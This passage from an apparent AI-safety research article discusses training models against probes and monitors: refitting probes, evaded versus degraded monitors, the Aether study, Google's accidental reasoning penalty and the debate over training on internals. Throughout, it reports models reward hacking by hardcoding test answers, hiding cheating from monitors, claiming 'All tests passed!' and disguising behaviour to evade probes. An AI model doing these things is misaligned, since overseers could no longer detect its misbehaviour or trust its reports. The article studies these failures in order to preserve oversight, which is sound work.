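If recalibration doesn't restore the monitor, engineers can fit a new probe of the same kind to the trained model's activations and test it on separate labelled cases. When the old probe fails and the new one works, the model still encodes the property, but differently.

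In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the fixed linear probes stopped flagging harmful answers, but new probes fitted to the two trained models reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, as good as before training.

But a refitted probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. One trained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish". A refitted probe scored the answer as harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it was partly detecting vocabulary.

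Accuracy on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Refitted probes for dishonesty scored 0.99 on cases like those used to fit them, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on a benchmark where users press the model to lie. The original model's probe scored only 0.73 on that benchmark, so training wasn't the main cause of the low scores.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* points out that such repairs are also limited because restoring a probe's access to what a model stores doesn't show that the model stores the right content.

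To find out why an old probe fails, engineers can measure representation drift by running the same text through the original and trained models and comparing their representations. It helps to repeat this throughout training, as Wong and colleagues did. Their models exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and their representations also drifted. A single comparison at the end would have shown both problems but not which came first.

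*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, and concluded that measured drift in representations does not by itself mean a probe has stopped working. Engineers therefore need labels as well as a drift measurement to tell whether a probe still works.

### Two tests on the file agent

Suppose joint training has finished, and engineers label 200 of the file agent's new deletions, half of them made after the user revoked permission. Before training, Monitor A caught 84 of 100 forbidden deletions at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly blocked 16 of 100 permitted ones. The fresh labels now give these hypothetical results:

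| Score | Permission revoked | Permission standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

At the old threshold, the gate blocks only 40 forbidden deletions. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises this to 70 but causes 20 false alarms. AUROC has fallen from 0.88 to 0.81, so recalibration recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

The engineers then run the 100 conversations with forbidden deletions through the original model, using the same probe and the old threshold.

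| | Original model's score blocks | Original model's score allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's score blocks | 38 | 2 |
| Trained model's score allows | 47 | 13 |

On the original model, the probe still catches 85 of the 100 deletions, about as many as before training. Of the 60 the gate now misses, 47 are therefore missed because the model's encoding changed, and a refitted probe would probably catch most of them. The engineers should also run the permitted deletions through the original model to check that false alarms haven't risen there.

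If the probe had also allowed most of the 60 when run on the original model, the agent would have learned to write things that the probe misjudges on either model, and the engineers would need labeled examples of the new kind of violation.

### Shuffled labels

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn to predict almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied probes for grammar. They gave each distinct word one random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

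*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a control is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for words it hasn't seen. High selectivity is therefore evidence that a probe does more than memorise words, but not that it detects the intended property.

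The simplest version for the permission probe is to shuffle the labels among conversations, refit the probe, and test it on other conversations with shuffled labels. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A much higher AUROC suggests a fault in the test, such as near-copies of the same conversation in both the training and test sets.

This simple shuffle can't reveal whether a probe relies on a cue that correlates with the labels. For example, users tend to revoke permission late in a conversation, so a probe might do well by detecting long conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem, in which a probe could predict success from an activation's position in the model's reasoning. It shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so the control probe could still use position. The real probes beat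 their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

For the file agent, engineers could train a control probe on labels shuffled among conversations of similar length. The gap between the real probe and the control would show how much the real probe detects beyond length.

The test needs many label shuffles, because the result of any one varies by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probes with both random labels and random directions, and judges each comparison by the spread of that control's results, since the two controls differ more in spread than in average. An AUROC of 0.56 is convincing if a thousand shuffles all score between 0.48 and 0.52, but not if their scores range from 0.42 to 0.58.

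### Forcing the gate and changing its partner

The tests so far examine the score. To see how the rest of the system uses it, engineers can save the agent's state just before a deletion and run it from there twice, once with the gate forced open and once with it forced shut. If the file disappears both times, the gate isn't controlling the deletion. The agent might, for example, overwrite the file with an empty one. Engineers can also use the two runs to estimate the task pull Δ.

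The closest published precedent is correcting concept scores by hand. Park corrected scores one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. On the bird photographs, five corrections raised accuracy from 72% to 97% in Park's model, which updates the remaining concepts after each correction. In the hard model, which does not update them, accuracy rose only from 67% to 77%.

On two other sets of photographs, the first few corrections made the stochastic model less accurate, even though the corrected values were true. Park attributes this to the method of correction, which pushes one score to a fixed value and moves all the other scores too. A bad result from a forced gate could likewise come from an unnatural input rather than a broken gate. Engineers could guard against this by also testing values that the monitor often produced in training.

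One proposed test pairs the monitor with a new component, but no one has published a trial of it on monitors. Engineers would train a second gated component on true permission labels, without the monitor, and then give it the monitor's scores. Suppose the new component handles 95% of cases correctly with true labels but only 70% with the monitor's scores, while the original component handles 94% with those same scores. The original component is probably using information in the scores that is unrelated to permission. Leakage measures for concept models are a statistical way to check for the same problem.

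The engineers would have to count forbidden deletions as failures. If they counted only finished tasks, a monitor that never blocked anything would look good with any partner. The test also makes little sense for an external gate with a fixed threshold, because the gate passes on too little of the score to carry much of a code.

### Evaded and degraded monitors

Training can make a monitor fail in two ways. Researchers at the AI safety group Aether Research call a monitor "evaded" when training lowers its scores for bad cases, and "degraded" when training makes good and bad cases harder to tell apart.

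Suppose forbidden deletions used to score about 0.9 and permitted ones about 0.3. If the scores fall to 0.4 and 0.1, the monitor has been evaded but may not be degraded, and lowering the threshold would fix the gate. If forbidden deletions stay at 0.9 and permitted ones rise to 0.8, the monitor has probably been degraded without being evaded. The gate still stops the forbidden deletions, but it also stops most of the permitted ones.

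The Aether researchers measured degradation with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the average scores of bad and good cases, in units of their typical spread:

d′ = (μ_bad − μ_good) / s, with s = √((σ²_bad + σ²_good)/2)

Here μ is a group's average score and σ its standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves, the score of a random bad case minus that of a random good case also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_bad − μ_good and standard deviation s√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

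AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. Because d′ keeps growing as AUROC approaches 1, it shows differences between very good monitors more clearly.

### The Aether Research study

The Aether study (2026) tested whether a monitor stays reliable if developers keep it out of training but train against a different one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on a programming task much like Taufeeque and colleagues', in which the model could hardcode the expected answers. Its reward was

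R = R_task − λ · P

where R_task is 1 if the code passes the test, P is the monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ here is the weight of the penalty. Some runs used a λ of 1, some used 0.5, and others raised it gradually from 0 to 1. A small penalty on length made hardcoding slightly more attractive. In runs that stayed honest, the task score levelled off at about 60%, so the model had a good deal to gain by cheating.

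There were six monitors. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 and the stronger DeepSeek-chat each served as two of them, one that read only the answer and one that also read the model's reasoning. Before training, Claude Haiku 3 separated hardcoded from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.90, and DeepSeek-chat did so with an AUROC of 0.99. The other two monitors were probes, one for deception in general and one fitted to human-written examples of cheating and honest code for these problems.

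Each run used one monitor to penalize the model and kept the other five for checking. The probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so they could fail only because the trained model wrote different text. The main comparisons include only runs in which the model at some point cheated on more than 10% of problems.

The model rarely evaded DeepSeek. When it learned to evade one version of Haiku, the other version usually rated the model's outputs as less suspicious too. Training against language-model monitors also made the probes slightly less sensitive to cheating. Training against probes seemed to affect the language-model monitors this way less often.

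d′ followed a different pattern. Most monitors lost a little accuracy even in control runs with no penalty, probably because the model's answers changed as it cheated more. After subtracting this loss, the researchers found that training against a probe degraded all four language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against Haiku degraded the probes, while training against DeepSeek made most of the other monitors better at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

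Across the runs, drops in suspicion were more closely linked between monitors than drops in d′ were. If this pattern holds, a held-out monitor is more likely to be evaded (its suspicion falls) than degraded (its d′ falls), and engineers could often fix it by resetting its threshold.

Wong and colleagues found a similar spillover between language-model judges. In three runs that trained Qwen3-4B against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34%.

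Some of what that model learned would probably mislead any reader. Of its cheating answers, 29% had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. Some answers printed "All tests passed!" Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented the spillover.

### A strong monitor that came to suspect honest answers

One Aether run shows how a model can degrade a monitor without evading it. The researchers trained the model against the version of Haiku that read its reasoning, and the model began to insist, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. This fooled the Haiku monitors, and their suspicion of cheating fell to zero.

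DeepSeek still rated the cheating answers as suspicious. But the model also wrote this way when its code was honest, so DeepSeek began to rate the honest answers as suspicious too. For the version of DeepSeek that read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes' scores for the two kinds of answer became about equally high, so the probes could no longer distinguish cheating from honest work.

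The practical damage is greater than the fall in AUROC suggests. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a monitor with a d′ of 3.75 catches about 98% of cheating answers at a 5% false positive rate, while one with a d′ of 1.25 catches about 35%.

An engineer who checked only the scores of cheating answers would have seen no problem with DeepSeek. The newly labelled examples therefore have to include honest behaviour from the trained system, because honest examples from before training would not contain the new style.

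The study used one starting model, one environment and a few dozen training runs. Each monitor had only a few runs, so the error bars are wide. The researchers have little confidence in the result for any particular pairing of monitors, and they can't explain why the monitor used in training sometimes degraded less than the held-out ones.

The results for evading DeepSeek are especially uncertain. When its suspicion score fell at all, it often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, so the researchers had to extrapolate from these small changes to estimate the effect of evading it completely. Because the study used a frozen copy, it also can't show how well the probes would work on the trained model's own activations.

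### A refitted probe that stayed close to chance

Another 2026 report trained Qwen3.6-27B with DPO, using two probes to choose the preferred answers, one meant to detect invented facts and the other weak reasoning. Over 200 training steps, the original probes' AUROCs stayed at about 0.50 and 0.34, while new probes, fitted at intervals to detect hallucinations, rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The report concludes from this rise that the model had learned along a direction that the original probes missed.

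The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. With 100 examples of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the start and end of the rise, 0.472 and 0.528, would both be within one standard error of chance. The report gives no margin of error. The steady rise across 11 measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring measurements used the same test examples and almost the same model, so they aren't independent.

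The report's measurements show an almost linear rise, with an increase of 0.026 over the first 100 steps and 0.030 over the last 100. Yet the report describes the rise as 2.6 times as steep in the second half of training, and cites this as a sign that the model was reorganising its representations.

A more basic problem is that the probe for invented facts was already at chance on this test before training, so training can't have made it lose the ability to detect them. The new probe fitted at step 0 was also at chance. Repeated shuffles of the labels would have shown how far AUROC varies by luck, and a run without the probes would have shown what DPO does by itself. The authors acknowledge that the final figure may be noise and that their tests of behaviour, with 25 examples per task, were too small.

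Their advice to refit probes after training is still sound, and Wehner and Fritz's refitted probes are much better evidence for it. In the report, every saved version of the model at first received identical scores because the software had silently failed to load the trained weights. The authors lost about ten hours of work before they noticed. Before comparing two models, engineers should confirm that their outputs differ on at least one prompt.

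### When to check, and how often

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning. A developer with many monitors can begin with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor to identify them, using only information available before the updated model is tested. When engineers could recheck only 30% of the monitors, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than the alternatives did.

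A check at the end of a long training run may come too late. In the Aether study, monitors usually degraded gradually, so a few checks during training would have given engineers a chance to stop. An early check isn't enough either. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe reward tracked accuracy for about 30 steps before diverging from it.

However, engineers can act on the results of each check. If they adjust the reward whenever a held-out monitor's score looks bad, and keep the changes that improve the score, they are optimising against that monitor even though its score never enters the loss.

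The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the distinction between validating and training against a detector with a search for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a phrase will probably find one. Training against a detector is like putting up a poster that offers £1,000,000 for saying a particular phrase in French, which will find whoever looks the phrase up first.

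Repeated checking can do harm when engineers keep adjusting the training until a model passes. Suppose half of all training runs produce a good model, and that good models pass the check 90% of the time and bad ones 5%. A model that passes then has about a 95% chance of being good. Restarting from scratch after each failure doesn't change this figure, because every run is a new draw from the same distribution. But if engineers adjust the training after each failure, they may end up with a method whose bad models pass half the time. If the other rates stay the same, a model that passes then has only a 64% chance of being good.

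Even an untouched detector can be too weak to help. In the essay's pessimistic case, only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Another essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment, so developers can't keep every useful measure out of training and have to choose which ones to hold out. This choice affects how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining would cost.

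Before training the file agent, engineers could schedule a few checks and decide what result would stop the run. Each check should use newly labelled deletions. The engineers could also keep one monitor unused until a final check at the end, preferably one that works differently from the rest. If the agent fails that check and they change the training in response, they will need a different monitor to test the next version.

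## When joint training undermines oversight

Reserving one monitor for a final check is a sensible precaution for the file agent. Some people want AI developers to go further and never train on a model's internals. Others think such a ban would exclude useful methods before anyone knows how dangerous they are.

### The case for a ban

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) gives the strictest version of the rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T to detect misbehaviour. They should train only on X, because training on T teaches the model to defeat T. For the file agent, X would be its commands and the finished folder, and T would be the permission probe.

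Suppose one training run in five produces a bad agent, meaning one that ignores withdrawn permission, and a check with the probe passes 95% of good agents and 5% of bad ones. An agent that passes then has about a 1.3% chance of being bad. Suppose the developers then train against the probe until bad agents pass as often as good ones. The training may have cut the share of bad agents from 20% to 5%, or it may not have changed it at all. The developers can't use the probe to tell which happened, because a pass no longer indicates whether an agent is good or bad.

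Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says developers should keep some measure of alignment out of training and avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. This would allow training on the permission probe as long as a sufficiently different check remained. But it is hard to know in advance what counts as sufficiently different. In the Aether study, for example, training against a probe reduced the accuracy of monitors that read only text.

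A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explained why internals seem more precious than other measures. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning that led to it, and then the activations behind that reasoning. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have taught the model to disguise its activations, and they have no earlier stage left to check.

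Mowshowitz thinks keeping a monitor's score out of the reward is the easy part, because developers also put pressure on the model whenever they act on the monitor's findings. Similarly, OpenAI researchers said that repairing only the flaws that a monitor reveals in a training environment might push the model towards cheating that the monitor misses, although they had found no evidence of this.

The experiments behind Mowshowitz's essay tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, so applying the rule to probes is an extrapolation. Most of the dispute is about whether the rule holds for probes.

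### The case for research

Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but should not train on its written reasoning, and few train on its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks only experiments can settle the question.

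Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a good enough test set to be worth keeping out of training, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy. This point also supports the critics' case. A detector too unreliable for a final check is also a poor source of reward, because training will reinforce outputs that exploit its mistakes.

Another commenter pointed out that developers have long trained on something like a probe. A reward model is often a language model with a linear layer on its last activations, and training on its scores has not obviously ruined interpretability. This is better evidence for running a probe on a frozen copy than on the live model. A reward model is usually a separate network, so the trained model can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

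The purpose of the training may matter as well. Nanda expects little harm to auditing if developers use a model's internals to train it not to fill its code with needless error handling. Training against cheating seems riskier, because it might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes a different use of internals, which is to choose what a model learns from each example. Suppose a training text contains correct arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how strongly the text affects each feature i:

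aᵢ = average over tokens t of fᵢ(t) · (dᵢ · ∇L(t))

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction in the activations, fᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. Developers can then look for a way to keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because pirate talk still lowers the loss on the training text, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire favours methods that don't work against the gradient in this way, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

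Unlike a probe penalty, such a method gives the model no direct reward for a low monitor score. But it depends on the features keeping their meanings while training changes the model, which Goodfire lists among the hardest open problems.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the test remains an independent check. Training tools have to use little compute, but a developer tests a finished model only once before release, so the test could use tools that need much more, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) or AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that the two sets of tools may share assumptions, which would limit their independence, and that developers would have to test any such split extensively before using it on a frontier model.

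Fel and colleagues' image experiments give some support to both sides, since after one intervention but not another, a nonlinear probe could recover information that a linear probe no longer could.

### Disguising a behaviour or giving it up

Much of the disagreement is about whether it is harder for a model to disguise the behaviour or to give it up. Nanda argues that training generally favours whatever is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, defeating the monitor only has to be harder to learn than that alternative.

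A simplified calculation shows what this involves. Let honest behaviour earn a task reward of r_h and misbehaviour earn r_m. Disguising the misbehaviour costs d, for example in extra steps. The monitor flags a share m of disguised misbehaviour and a share f of honest behaviour, and each flag costs c. Disguise then earns more than honesty when

d + c(m − f) < r_m − r_h

In the earlier example, the file agent earned a reward of 1 for a full clean-up with forbidden deletions and 0.4 for stopping. Suppose that disguising the deletions reduces its reward by 0.1 and that the monitor flags 15% of disguised deletions.

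| Penalty c | Honest option | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward, disguised | Average reward, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop (0.4) | 5% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Stop (0.4) | 5% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Ask the user and finish (0.9) | 5% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Stop (0.4) | 15% | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The agent can do better by behaving honestly, either because the penalty is large or because it has a good honest option. A larger penalty helps only if the monitor flags disguised misbehaviour more often than honest behaviour. In the last row, it flags both equally often, so no penalty is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

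Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments fit this account. In their coding task, models were more likely to end up honest with a larger probe penalty or a larger KL penalty. The KL penalty in effect raises d, because the original model would rarely write either hardcoded answers or the convoluted justifications that get them past a probe. For all four models in the study, when both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat.

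When the penalties were too low, some models learned to describe hardcoding as good engineering, and others flooded the context with noise. By the end of training, such answers often got lower probe scores than honest ones, so m was effectively below f. Raising the penalty then would have favoured these answers over honest ones.

In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict before training whether a model's reasoning will remain monitorable. They separate the reward for the model's final output from the reward for the text of its reasoning, and ask whether the same reasoning can earn both while still describing what the model does.

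- The rewards are in conflict if it can't. For example, the model may have to cheat to pass the tests while a monitor penalizes any mention of cheating.
- The rewards are orthogonal if it can. A reward for writing in capital letters doesn't stop a model from announcing its plan to cheat.
- The rewards are aligned if reasoning that scores well also improves the output, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.

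They trained models to insert backdoors into code and to keep track of a series of coin flips. Monitoring stopped working under conflicting rewards but kept working under the other two kinds of reward. In the coin task, a length penalty was enough to cause a conflict, because the model began using abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why no hiding appeared in some earlier experiments.

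Asking whether the rewards conflict also seems useful for probes, although Kaufmann and colleagues tested only written reasoning. The file agent's rewards conflict if it needs forbidden deletions to finish its tasks, but not if asking the user works nearly as well.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating, or reward hacking, to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

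These percentages measure different things, so it helps to put them on one scale. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be these at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks mentioned in the model's text fell by only about a tenth. A measure based on the model's vocabulary would have shown a large improvement.

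In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from comparing only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

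With activation monitors too, a penalty in the reward can teach a model to hide what is penalised, even when no gradient passes through the monitor. A falling monitor score is poor evidence of better behaviour unless someone also measures the behaviour directly.

The mechanism is less likely to carry over to activations. A model samples the words of its reasoning, so reinforcement learning can directly make a word like "hack" less probable. It doesn't sample its activations, so reinforcement learning changes them only as a side effect. A model may also be able to leave out a sentence without doing much worse at the task, but it may need some internal representation of a shortcut to take it. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling their written reasoning.

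Developers can refit a probe that fails, but no one can recover a plan from the model's output if the model never wrote it down. Unwritten reasoning could still weaken probes, because much of a probe's accuracy can come from clues in the text.

### Conditions that separate good outcomes from bad

Five conditions seem to explain most of the differences between experiments. The table shows what each would require of the file agent's training.

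| Condition | What it would require | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| An honest way to earn the reward | The agent can finish most tasks without forbidden deletions | Moderate |
| Detection accuracy | The monitor catches the kinds of forbidden deletion that the agent could learn | Strong |
| Amount of optimisation | Training stops before the score and fresh labels diverge | Strong |
| Route from score to model | No gradient passes through the monitor into the agent | Moderate |
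| An independent check | Engineers keep a different kind of monitor, or fresh labels, out of training | Mostly a matter of logic |

A model seems more likely to learn to evade its monitor when it has no easy honest way to earn the reward. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to detect, so honest behaviour could not earn the reward. When they ran identical answers through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so part of it came from changed activations rather than changed wording. The difference between Taufeeque and colleagues' results on drift and those of Wong and colleagues, who used problems that were harder to solve honestly, fits this pattern, although the two setups also differed in other ways. Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments are better controlled but deal only with text.

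Cundy and Gleave provide the most direct evidence on the role of detection accuracy, because they varied their lie detector's true positive rate. The exact threshold probably applies only to their setup. Wong and colleagues showed, through a comparison with random errors, that average accuracy can also be misleading. The type of probe may matter too. Gupta and Jenner's models learned to evade probes that score each token separately, but not probes that took the highest score in an answer or used attention to combine tokens.

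A monitor can become less reliable the longer a model is trained against it. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers trained coding agents with a reward that included a monitor of their written reasoning. With a little training, the agents became more capable and cheated no more than before. With further training, they learned to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Engineers can't infer a safe number of training steps from such results, because Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe reward failed within 100 steps, while Goodfire reports that its hallucination probes held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

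Fel and colleagues' single runs and the policy-gradient argument both suggest that training on a probe's score damages the probe less when the score is used as a reward than when gradients pass through the probe. One commenter on Nanda's essay expected the opposite, with reinforcement learning teaching a model to evade many probes and gradients breaking only the probe in use. The Aether study gives this some support, since training against one monitor sometimes degraded others even though the study's probes ran on a frozen copy of the model. Avoiding gradients may therefore protect the model's encoding but not the other monitors.

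Engineers obviously can't validate a monitor with its own score. It is less clear how independent a second monitor has to be, and the Aether study is too small to settle that. Fresh labels avoid the problem if people can recognise violations without a monitor's help. People can tell whether an agent acted after permission was withdrawn, but they may not be able to judge its motives.

### Training that makes internals easier to read

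Training can also improve a monitor's access to what a model represents. In one toy experiment, a researcher trained small transformers to move through a grid. The models received only the pattern of nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to infer their position from the history. The researcher then froze each model and fitted a linear probe to predict its position from its activations.

With ordinary next-token training, the probe identified the exact position about 71% of the time. When the models also had to predict further ahead, its accuracy rose to about 95%. A strong nonlinear probe couldn't recover the position from the ordinary model either, so predicting ahead seems to have added information rather than just made existing information easier to read. The gap grew when the researcher made the models four times larger, because the ordinary model became harder to probe.

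The researcher expected a method in which a model predicts its own next internal state to do best, but two simpler methods that predict several upcoming tokens did just as well. The internal-state method produced a more compact representation, but this didn't reduce the compute the monitor needed or make it more robust.

Whether a user has withdrawn permission is a similar fact, because it depends on the history rather than the latest command. Predicting ahead might therefore help the file agent's probe, and the researcher proposes testing permission in a simulated environment with tools. This training did not use the monitor's score, so the models were not rewarded for making it wrong. The result has no bearing on deception, because a model may do better by keeping a deceptive plan hard to detect, and an objective that rewards prediction does not reward it for exposing the plan.

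### What developers say they do

The leading developers' public statements are mostly about written reasoning. OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers avoid putting strong pressure on this reasoning, and Google says it doesn't penalize it. No leading developer appears to have published a comparable rule on training with probe scores. The probes Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini detect misuse and aren't used as a training reward. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, would be very surprised if frontier developers trained on internals in the near future, mainly because of the engineering effort it would take.

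A policy of keeping a monitor out of training may not be enough to keep it out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning in some of Anthropic's training to the reward function. The error affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. A held-out probe could leak into a reward in the same way, so engineers should check the training code as well as the plan.

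OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let graders read the reasoning of some recent models during reinforcement learning. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. Google's accident may have done more damage because its penalty specifically targeted cheating, while a grader that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily lower the score when the model admits to a hack.

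People also disagree about who has the burden of proof. A commenter on Nanda's essay thinks it is inverted, because they expect developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide things. Nanda replies that this would be easy to show, but that critics would also need to show that the technique doesn't work or that the tools it breaks were important.

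Critics would have the easier task because they can demonstrate hiding in a small model where they know the right answers. To show that a large model is not hiding anything, a developer needs a check that training hasn't compromised, and the two sides disagree about whether any such check would remain. Google could count silent hacks because it could identify hacks without relying on the model's admissions.

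It therefore seems reasonable to ask developers for evidence before they train an important model on its internals. Developers of the file agent could train it with and without the probe penalty, then label a few hundred deletions from each version. If the penalized agent got lower permission scores but made just as many forbidden deletions, they would know before release that the training had made the probe less reliable.
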